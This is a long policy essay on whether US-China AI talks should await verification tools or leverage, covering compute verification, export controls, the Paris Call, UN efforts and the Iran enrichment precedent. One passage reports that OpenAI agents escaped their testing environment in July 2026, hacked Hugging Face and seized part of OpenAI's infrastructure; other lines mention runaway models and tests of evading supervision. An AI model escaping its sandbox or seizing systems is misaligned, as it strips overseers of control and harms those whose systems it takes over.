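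Inspectors also have to confirm that a model came from the training run its developer declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method called proof of learning, in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used. A checker then repeats parts of the training and compares the results. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. The checker could work there to keep the model secret. The developer would hand over hashes first and then the encrypted originals. Computers in the center would run the tests, and only the results would leave it.

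A confirmed training record does not cover undeclared runs or later changes to the model. Small modifications take little computing power, so Harack and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to police fully once copies of a model have spread. If the agreement limits what models can do, someone also has to test the model, and MIRI's summary notes that in 2026 AI abilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

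### Inspectors and insiders

On-site inspectors could start work sooner than most of these devices. MIRI's researchers think inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately if the host country lets them in. Governments resist inspection partly because it can expose secrets. Inspectors also see only the sites they can enter, and nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

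If monitoring leaves doubts about a data center, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting its power and checking that it stays off, which is a very reliable option. A halt to all use of certain chips is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on what those chips do. But most proposals for a pause let people keep using existing models, which run on the same chips, so switching off all those chips would go far beyond the pause and badly damage a country's AI industry.

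Spies and whistleblowers can reveal violations that other verification methods miss, including hidden sites. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use features built into chips, network taps and sensors, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could use them first. Their effectiveness is uncertain, because a small and loyal staff may keep a secret, and intelligence agencies often cannot show their evidence to others.

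Several imperfect methods can add up to a good one. If three independent methods each have a 60 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 percent. But the methods may not be independent, because a government that carefully hides a building will probably also be careful about who works there.

### How soon the tools could be ready

The most detailed estimate is in a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could spread training over many small data centers, better methods would quickly make models more capable for the same computing power, and treaties might have to cover secret military uses.

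They report three main findings. First, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Some agreements need only existing hardware, while rules on AI development and use in data centers would need new equipment, which states could have within a few years if they made a serious effort. Second, some activities will probably remain very hard to check for technical and political reasons, above all the use of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Third, research and government action now can make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

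| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centers | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
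| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause or a cap on training belongs in the fifth row, so by this estimate no government could have verified one properly in 2025. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, like the one Bessent described in November 2026, would come close to the last row. It would be harder to verify than a cap on training, even though it is easier to promise.

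The time needed to set up verification depends on the method. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips after several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and sell enough of them to make up a meaningful share of those in use. Some chips already have features for confidential computing, which lets others check a computation without seeing the data, but MIRI's researchers doubt that these could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is much more research, cheats could get around most of the technical layers of verification.

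The 2026 experiments have made the estimate for sensors more believable, but they have not shown that anyone can run a full system across a data center. The five years start when states begin a serious effort, so they will not necessarily end in 2030.

### Working tools and granted access

"Verification first" can mean that, before anyone accepts a limit, either the tools must work or the other government must let inspectors in. The first demand requires technical work from the people building the tools, while the second requires a political decision by the other government.

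Building working verification tools is mainly an engineering task. The United States and China could each fund the research and test the devices in their own data centers without conceding anything, while diplomats meet. Granting access is a political decision, and the state that grants it gives something up immediately. That state can ask for something in return if access is an outcome of the talks, but not if access is a precondition.

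Inspectors' access and the development of monitoring tools can each go ahead without the other, up to a point. Inspectors could count chips before the sensors are ready, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't need a government's permission to test a probe on a chip in a laboratory. But Kimpson's detector needs a recording of permitted work on the same chips it will monitor. The final tests of a system like that can take place only after the host has granted access, so a government that insists on fully proven tools before it discusses access may be asking for the impossible.

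### Can verification become an excuse for delay?

A government can delay an agreement indefinitely by demanding proven verification tools or access to its rival first. Critics of a tool can always think of a new way to cheat, and nobody has defined how well a tool must work. A government that dislikes limits can also ask for access it knows its rival will refuse, and then blame the rival.

Waiting can also make verification harder, because the cap needed to prevent a given ability keeps falling as training methods improve. If it fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁶ calculations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ within five years. A secret site would need about 8,000 H100s to reach the original cap within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can spot, but only about 33 to reach the lower cap in the same time. The sensors would be much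 better by then, but inspectors would have to find far smaller sites to put them in.

Supporters of verification reply that states can agree in advance on what the checks must achieve. For example, negotiators could require a good chance of finding any secret run above a certain size before it finishes. They could then accept imperfect checks and improve them. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might at first examine training runs only after they end, and later check earlier stages too. While inspections happen only afterward, a developer could complete a forbidden run before anyone noticed, but the other side would at least find out.

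There are also ways to tell whether a government is stalling. If it says it is waiting for better tools, it should be funding them, especially when a small team could build a demonstration device in only a few months. If it demands access to other countries' data centers, it should be willing to grant the same access to its own.

The reply is less convincing for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that progress on detecting them may be harder than progress on tracking new chips or monitoring known data centers. If they are right, negotiators may never be certain that no hidden site exists, even after more research, and would have to decide how large a hidden site they would accept.

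## The case for talking without preconditions

People who favor unconditional talks argue that two governments cannot settle most of what an agreement would have to define, such as how large a hidden data center they would tolerate, until their officials have met. They think regular contact gives both sides a common vocabulary, officials who know whom to call, and small agreements that can support larger ones. In their view, the talks may lead to a pause, inspections and caps, but neither side should have to accept any of these before talks begin.

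Preconditions also help anyone who wants no talks at all. An American senator who distrusts China can obstruct talks without openly opposing them by insisting on a condition that Beijing will reject. A Chinese official who fears exposing the country's laboratories can call the same condition an insult. Each added condition makes talks less likely to start. If talks require three conditions and the other side has a 60 percent chance of meeting each one independently, the talks have only about a 22 percent chance of starting. In practice, the chance would be somewhat higher because a government that meets one condition is more likely to meet the next.

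Early contact may also change how much a state is willing to concede. A state that values an agreement at 100 units, and gives the talks a 10 percent chance of success, should give up no more than 10 units for them. If a year of small successes raises its estimate to 40 percent, it should be willing to give up as much as 40. It would then accept a pause that meant a loss of 25 units, which it would have refused as a precondition. But contact can also go badly, and a broken promise about something small would lower the estimate.

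### What governments give away and learn in small steps

The United States and China have already agreed in principle on the first step, a channel for incident alerts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to be open about near misses as well, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sending an alert can be embarrassing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*. If Washington had warned Beijing that week, it would have admitted that a leading American laboratory had lost control of its agents, and perhaps revealed how. Chinese officials would have learned what to look for on their own networks, and that no American agency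 had sent the agents. The weakness of any such channel is that when no alert arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether there was no accident or the other side concealed one.

Exchanging test methods is less awkward, because neither side has to hand over a model or admit to a failure. When officials explain how they measure whether a model can, for example, break into a network or evade supervision, they reveal which dangers they take seriously and which they have not thought to test for. A developer who has seen the test questions can also train a model to pass them, and some tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons contain knowledge that nobody should spread. In return, each government learns whether the other means the same thing when it calls a model safe.

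American testers already do some of this with partners. In November 2024, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched a network for cooperation on AI safety (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Its founding members included the United States but not China.

Shared standards require more, because the parties would have to agree on which tests a developer must run and which results should stop it from going further. Each government would give up some of its companies' freedom, and a strict standard would affect the country with the most advanced models first. Each would also learn what limit the other wants. None of this works without common terminology. A Chinese-language report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), lists uniform terminology and comparable evaluations among the things Guterres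 said countries need to work together. Washington and Beijing could not agree on a common name for their dialogue in September.

Rules for emergencies would set out who can order a model shut down, how fast it must happen, and what a country under attack by a runaway model may do in the meantime. Two governments might promise, for example, not to retaliate for 48 hours while both investigate. Each would give up some freedom to hit back and would have to tell the other who can switch a system off, including any cases where nobody can. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify an agreement on AI emergencies in data centers. That matters less for emergency rules than for a cap, because in a real emergency both governments will usually want the model stopped.

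Small countries make a similar demand. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a buyer should be able to cut off its access to a foreign model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

Some former American officials make a more pragmatic case, arguing that talks can be worthwhile even if they produce no agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States because it shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. Without it, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

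This is a good answer to people in Washington who see talks as a favor to Beijing, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that talks build trust. Chinese officials can also read Chu's remarks, and a delegation that expects the other side to look for weaknesses will bring prepared statements and few engineers.

### Altman's one page

Sam Altman thinks a useful agreement between the United States and China could fit on a single page. In an interview with *Fortune* on September 11, 2026, he said that Trump and Xi would deserve a joint Nobel Peace Prize for something that "should be easy to agree to" (Ma 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). The first part of the page would list the rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) that developers must satisfy "before anyone proceeds." The second part would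 describe how the two countries or an international body would check that everyone follows the rules and that neither country gains a dangerous concentration of power.

Altman argues that each country fears the other will reach superintelligence first, but that neither should risk losing control of its own systems to win. Safety rules therefore must not leave either side behind. He said a ban on AI that keeps improving itself probably would not be enough, but that even an agreement on some shared standards and testing would be a wonderful accomplishment.

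That last remark describes a small step, but the page is a much larger one. If developers must satisfy rules before they proceed, a developer who fails has to stop, which amounts to a pause triggered by test results. To tell whether a country is pulling far ahead, overseers need most of the access and equipment that advocates of verification want. Leaders could sign such a page quickly because it leaves the difficult terms to the people who write the annexes. Altman's page is more convincing as an opening statement of aims for negotiations, and he did not ask either country to do anything before talks begin.

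The Lowy Institute article, published four days later, takes up the Nobel idea and suggests that allied governments flatter Trump into a deal. It argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. Trump could then accept limits on pace "without actually conceding anything in relative terms." Beijing could see the same reasoning as a request to stay in second place. The article also admits that a deal between Washington and Beijing is not very comforting for other countries, which share the risk but have little influence.

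### The United Nations track

Those other countries have a forum at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. All 193 member states have a seat in the Dialogue. The panel has 40 experts, and Guterres hopes it will replace hype and fear with shared evidence, the United Nations in India reports. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or when used by people who mean harm (UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*).

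The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on July 6 and 7. GDN Online noted that the organizers did not intend it to produce a treaty. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. These countries could take part only in a meeting without preconditions.

On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to develop it within a year. allAfrica lists its elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks," according to Xinhua's *UN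 chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

His own technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the plan more modestly, as something countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Many countries need help building that infrastructure. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six.

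The framework could do a lot of good in countries that do not build frontier models, but its effect on countries that do is harder to see. Independent oversight is the most demanding item on Guterres's list, and it would need access that the United States and China have not offered. The Bridgetown organizers left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. Trump had rejected global AI regulation four days earlier. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year he set will fall to his successor.

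### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron took a narrower approach and got governments and companies to sign the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, on November 9, as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the discussion but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

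The text's firmest promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.

Much of the rest is looser. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves them room to decline. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognized by national authorities, but a country without such standards has nothing to enforce. On incident alerts, they "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas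 that urgently need results, but the Canadian version from the day before does not contain the word. Neither version specifies who would verify what.

The declaration contains no common risk limits, deadlines or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks enforcement power. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. This would give it some force if large economies agreed.

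### Can talk take the place of restraint?

Governments had been issuing declarations on AI for three years before the Paris Call. Computer Weekly lists both the United States and China among the signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risk. The 2024 testing network included the United States but not China. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that China signed an earlier Paris declaration in February 2025, which the United States did not sign. Neither country signed the 2026 Paris Call. Companies trained ever more capable models throughout this period.

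Critics conclude that talks can become a substitute for restraint. A president facing calls for a pause can point to the next meeting, and a company can point to what it has signed. Either side can also walk away without penalty, as happened when the official US-China dialogue lapsed after its first round in 2024, so attendance is almost no evidence of intent. Delay also carries risk because AI capabilities are growing quickly. According to the Lowy Institute, the length of coding task that leading models can complete on their own doubled in about five months. At that pace, it would grow more than fivefold in the year that Guterres allows for his framework.

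Supporters of unconditional talks can answer that refusing to talk has not produced restraint either. Neither Washington nor Beijing slowed its companies down during the gap in their dialogue. Talks can displace a pause only if one would otherwise have happened, and neither government was preparing one. The freedom to leave also helps persuade a suspicious government to enter, and negotiators can add penalties for leaving once the participants have something to lose. Supporters expect modest agreements to tighten over time, as some weak treaties have. Some advocates of leverage would accept talks too, as long as Washington signs nothing.

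The answer is persuasive about the two presidents, who were not going to pause anyway, but weaker about legislatures. A lawmaker who is undecided about the Sanders and Casar bill could reasonably prefer to wait while talks look promising, and such talks can go on for years. The talks would then delay restraint, even though no diplomat intended it.

### Telling progress from delay

A government that is stalling will agree to anything that requires no sacrifice, including more meetings. The best sign that talks are useful is therefore a sacrifice the government would not have made without them.

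The incident channel offers an early test. The two governments could publish the kinds of incident that require an alert, name the offices that will handle them and run a drill. They could do all of this within months and without revealing any secrets. If they still haven't agreed which incidents require an alert after several more meetings, at least one of them probably does not want the channel to work. If a government sent a real alert about a failure at one of its own laboratories before journalists found out, that would be a stronger sign of commitment than any of these steps.

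Outsiders might never hear of such an alert, since both governments would have reasons to keep it quiet. The governments could publish a yearly count without details, but they could easily pad it with trivial cases, so it would mean little unless they also published their criteria. The equivalent for shared testing would be for testers from both countries to examine the same model, perhaps one anyone can download, and publish their results side by side even where they disagree.

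## The case for gaining leverage first

People who want to build leverage first doubt that hotlines and shared tests will ever persuade a government to hold back its best companies. They expect the terms of any agreement to depend on how strong each side is when serious bargaining starts, but they disagree about how to use that strength. Some Americans want to keep their country's lead and avoid any binding agreement. Others want to use the lead to force China into a mutual slowdown. For China, the same reasoning supports catching up, or getting American restrictions lifted, before accepting any limits.

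### Keeping the lead and signing nothing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, welcomes talks with China but opposes binding commitments. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* cites two earlier treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

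R Street expects both problems with AI, because it sees no equivalent of tonnage to count and no way to tell an honest research program from a cheating one. It would therefore limit the talks to shared concerns, crisis channels and military uses of AI, none of which would slow American companies. It also objected to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, because finance officials might negotiate binding commitments just to have something to show at a summit.

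The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and is a good warning about treaties that lack them. The naval case supports R Street less well. Battleships were easy to measure and Japan announced its departure, so poor verification was not the main problem. The treaty had allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and a state that accepts such an unequal limit may leave as soon as it is able to.

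The Trump administration's reasons are simpler. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States will stay ahead (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He rejected a slowdown in September for the same reason, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument about a moratorium. If winning is worth more than anything China could offer, the United States has no reason to trade away its lead.

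Rendall and colleagues answer that racing is dangerous even for the leading country. The leader might be overtaken, fear of a sudden breakthrough might start a war, and either country might lose control of the systems it builds. They do not think China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet, so an American push to get there first could provoke the competition it is meant to win. R Street's advice makes sense if the main danger is a stronger China, but it offers little protection against an American system that escapes control.

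### Using the lead to force a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want the United States to use its lead to get an agreement. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that collaboration was the rational response to Chinese advances. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they argue that China will not accept a deal on "pacing," or slower development, that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore also want Washington to be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, to encourage a deal that slows both countries.

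China might refuse an equal slowdown because it would take longer to catch up. Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If both countries then develop at half speed, China will need sixteen months to reach the present American level, and American models will have improved by then. The threat of losing chips is meant to make refusal less attractive. China might accept a slowdown while behind if refusing would leave it even further behind.

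The October article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing," describes the exchange. The natural order would be for Washington to state the threat and the offer together, and impose the restrictions only if China refused. NATO similarly combined a threat and an offer in 1979, when it decided to deploy new missiles while negotiating about them.

American officials have several ways to slow Chinese AI development. They can restrict sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but the effect would build slowly because chips already in China would keep working. Restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad would work faster. It is harder to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of an American one, because they can disguise who is sending the questions.

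For the threat to work, China must expect refusal to cost more than agreement. Let *A* be the cost to China of accepting the slowdown and *h* the harm that throttling would do if China had no other source of computing power. Let *r* be the share of that harm China can avoid with its own chips or other suppliers. Finally, let *p* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Washington throttles if China refuses, and *q* the chance that it throttles even if China agrees. China should accept when

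*A* < (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *r*) × *h*.

With *h* at 100, *r* at 0.4, *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, China should accept any slowdown that does it less than 42 units of harm. If new chip factories raise *r* to 0.7, that threshold drops to 21. If instead China comes to believe that it will probably face throttling whatever it does, and *q* rises to 0.7, the threshold drops to 12, so the threat needs to come with a believable promise to stop throttling if China agrees.

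Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now president of the AI Policy Network, thinks the United States already has more leverage than China. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written for Townhall as Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he proposes a "competition floor." Above it, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls, while below it the two governments would coordinate on AI as a weapon and on runaway AI. Beall says that when he visited Beijing, his Chinese counterparts complained about the controls and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. He takes this as a sign that pressure works, and says the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage."

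That explanation of Geneva is doubtful, because Washington had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The difference by 2026 was in the models. Beall himself points to Anthropic's Mythos, which could find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. His plan also gives up much of the leverage he describes. If America tightens the controls regardless of what China does, *p* and *q* are equal, and the controls give China no reason to agree to anything. But he asks only for one sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side with authority to follow it up, which China may want anyway.

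### What China has asked for

Chinese complaints about export controls are common, but explicit conditions for accepting a limit on AI are much rarer. The closest thing to an official position is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023. It claims equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that hold other countries back, and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. Negotiating a limit there would involve many countries that object to American controls, which helps explain the choice of venue.

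Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American debate in September 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports Chinese experts' view that both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve US technological dominance. The experts called instead for coordination among major economies and open, inclusive governance. The article treats Dario Amodei's call to slow down as a plan to protect the American lead. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's plan included export controls to slow China. Hsiao reports that Xi used the BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi that same month to propose a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries. Such a network would give China partners and influence that do not depend on US permission.

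In private, Beall heard complaints about export controls, limits on renting computing power abroad, and the blacklisting of companies, in that order. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, one counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." These are an American advocate's accounts of what unnamed people said, so they are weak evidence of policy. But the remark suggests a fear that the weaker party to such an arrangement loses.

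None of these statements makes lifting the controls a precondition for talks, and China opened the AI dialogue with the controls in place. It is unknown whether China would demand their removal before accepting a cap, because Washington has not publicly proposed a cap.

A government can support limits on AI and still want to catch up before agreeing to them. If it expects the gap to close, it gets better terms by waiting, and China has taken a similar line on nuclear arms. A pause at present levels would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, but a common ceiling somewhat above the best American models would let both countries reach the same level. American companies would get there first and then have to wait. R Street warns against such a wait because it would let other nations catch up.

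### Chips as a bargaining tool

Export licenses are useful in bargaining because a government can grant them in stages, attach terms and later revoke them. They can also help with verification. According to an analysis from Fudan University, foreign buyers seeking American exemptions would probably have to prove that they had no owners in embargoed countries such as China, and Washington might monitor the chips' use throughout their life. If the United States sold chips to China on condition of similar monitoring, it would gain some verification access.

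The Trump administration has mostly asked for money in return for allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales there for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). On December 8, Trump announced that companies could sell more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, for a 25 percent share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). The offer was valuable, but Washington obtained no limit on AI in exchange. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argued that the United States got little for chips that China did not want.

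China did want some H200s. In July 2026, Chinese officials told leading companies they could apply to buy them if they stated how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) put the possible total below 200,000 and cited worries about cybersecurity and the domestic chip industry. Analysts in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, saw the H200s as a temporary way around a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still China's aim.

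Sales started slowly. On July 14, the US export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A training run that 100,000 H200s could finish in a month would take 10,000 of them most of a year.

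On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter and left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast. Whatever caused the halt, Washington cannot threaten to cut off sales that have already stopped. It can offer to restart them, but Beijing was rationing the chips even when they were available.

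Washington was meanwhile tightening other controls. A rule announced on November 15 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

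The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent was therefore responsible for both the AI talks and the new pressure, which would have made it easy to link the two. But BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls, and named nothing China could do to have it relaxed. The summit still went ahead but produced no published limit on AI, so the pressure didn't end the talks or visibly win a concession.

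### How the leverage wears away

Export controls may also push China to become independent of American chips sooner, which would make the controls useless. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that they strengthen China's motives for acquiring AI capabilities by worsening the shortage of resources. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Selling them chips preserves the option of cutting off supply later, but it also helps Chinese developers train better models in the meantime, and Beijing's rationing shows that it recognizes the risk of dependence.

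Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how much computing power the United States would have for each unit available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. Under the stricter policy, Washington ends H200 sales and enforces its controls on smuggling and rented computing.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
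|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under strict and loose controls, strict controls give the United States a bigger advantage in every column. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly, the United States has a fivefold advantage in 2030, the same as under loose controls with slow growth. Strict controls would still give it the larger advantage in 2027, so a government that chose them to gain leverage would need to use that leverage within a few years.

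China can apply pressure too. Rhodium expects American policy to drift between the two paths, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. Controls may also, less obviously, weaken Washington's influence. The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* argues that a country already treated as an outcast in an important field has less reason to protect its good standing, and so less reason to avoid military aggression. This argument is speculative, but it fits the formula above, in which punishment works only if good behavior would avoid it.

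Another difficulty is that a country far ahead has the most leverage but the least wish to stop, because it expects to win. If its rival catches up, it may want a deal but have much less to bargain with. A government that fears its own country's AI systems may still want to stop while ahead, since a larger lead does not reduce that fear. Anthropic argues for export controls on those grounds, but the president, who sets export policy, has rejected a slowdown.

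If Washington says "slow down with us or lose your chips" while refusing to slow down itself, Beijing will have reason to suspect that the chip restrictions will stay whatever it agrees to. The US administration could make the offer more believable by publishing the limits it would place on American companies and the controls it would lift once China accepted the same limits.

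## Do conditions for opening talks win concessions or cost time?

Governments have often set conditions for opening arms talks, and some of the resulting disputes closely resemble those over AI. A government may ask the other side to halt an activity, agree on what a treaty will cover, bring in another country, or concede in an unrelated dispute. The longest dispute over a halt concerned Iran, where inspectors counted centrifuges while diplomats argued about whether to meet.

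### Iran and the demand to stop enriching

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need no more than 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. Iran enriched uranium gas in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that engineers link in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so other governments cared a great deal about how many Iran had.

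In October 2003, a year after exiles exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran and obtained a promise to suspend enrichment. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), Iran widened the suspension in February 2004 to cover making and testing centrifuges, then went back on that part in June.

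A firmer deal followed in November 2004. Under the text reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Paris Agreement* (2004), Iran agreed to stop making, importing, installing and running centrifuges, and to stop converting uranium into the gas that feeds them. Inspectors would confirm the suspension within weeks, and it would last while negotiations on a long-term arrangement continued. The Europeans promised talks on technology, trade and security. They also accepted that the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation."

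The demand for a halt won a concession from Iran. Iran had wanted to keep 20 centrifuges running, but gave that up while the IAEA's board was waiting for its answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment*. The concession was fairly small, because Iran could restart whenever it liked. Refusing looked dangerous, since the board could send the case to the UN Security Council and American troops had recently overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq.

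In August 2005 the Europeans proposed a long-term deal under which Iran would not make its own nuclear fuel. Iran had stopped enriching uranium to negotiate the future of its program, and the Europeans now wanted it to give up enrichment entirely. Iran rejected the offer and restarted uranium conversion that month. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator at the time, later said that technicians had finished equipping part of the conversion plant at Isfahan while he was talking with the Europeans.

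Iran resumed centrifuge tests in February 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that it completed its first cascade of 164 machines in March and was building two more by mid-April.

On May 31, 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice offered to join the European talks with Iran, which the United States had stayed out of until then, but only after Iran had verifiably stopped all enrichment. In *Press Conference on Iran*, Rice (2006) said the condition would show "whether Iran is serious about negotiation" and keep Iran from advancing during the talks. Both reasons also appear in the argument about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), a foreign policy research institute in Washington, welcomed the offer. Its president, Jessica Tuchman Mathews, said, "It makes no sense to talk while they build."

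Rice had some reason to expect success, since Iran had suspended enrichment for the Europeans. Iranian officials were also hinting that they might accept research-scale work with a small number of centrifuges, according to DW's *UN Veto Powers, Germany Reach Deal on Iran*. They may not have meant it, but American diplomats could not find out in talks because the condition required Iran to switch off every centrifuge first.

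Rice also stressed that the Europeans, the IAEA's board and the Security Council had all endorsed the condition. Their support put more pressure on Iran, but it also made the condition harder to abandon, because a US president who dropped it would undercut allies and a UN text.

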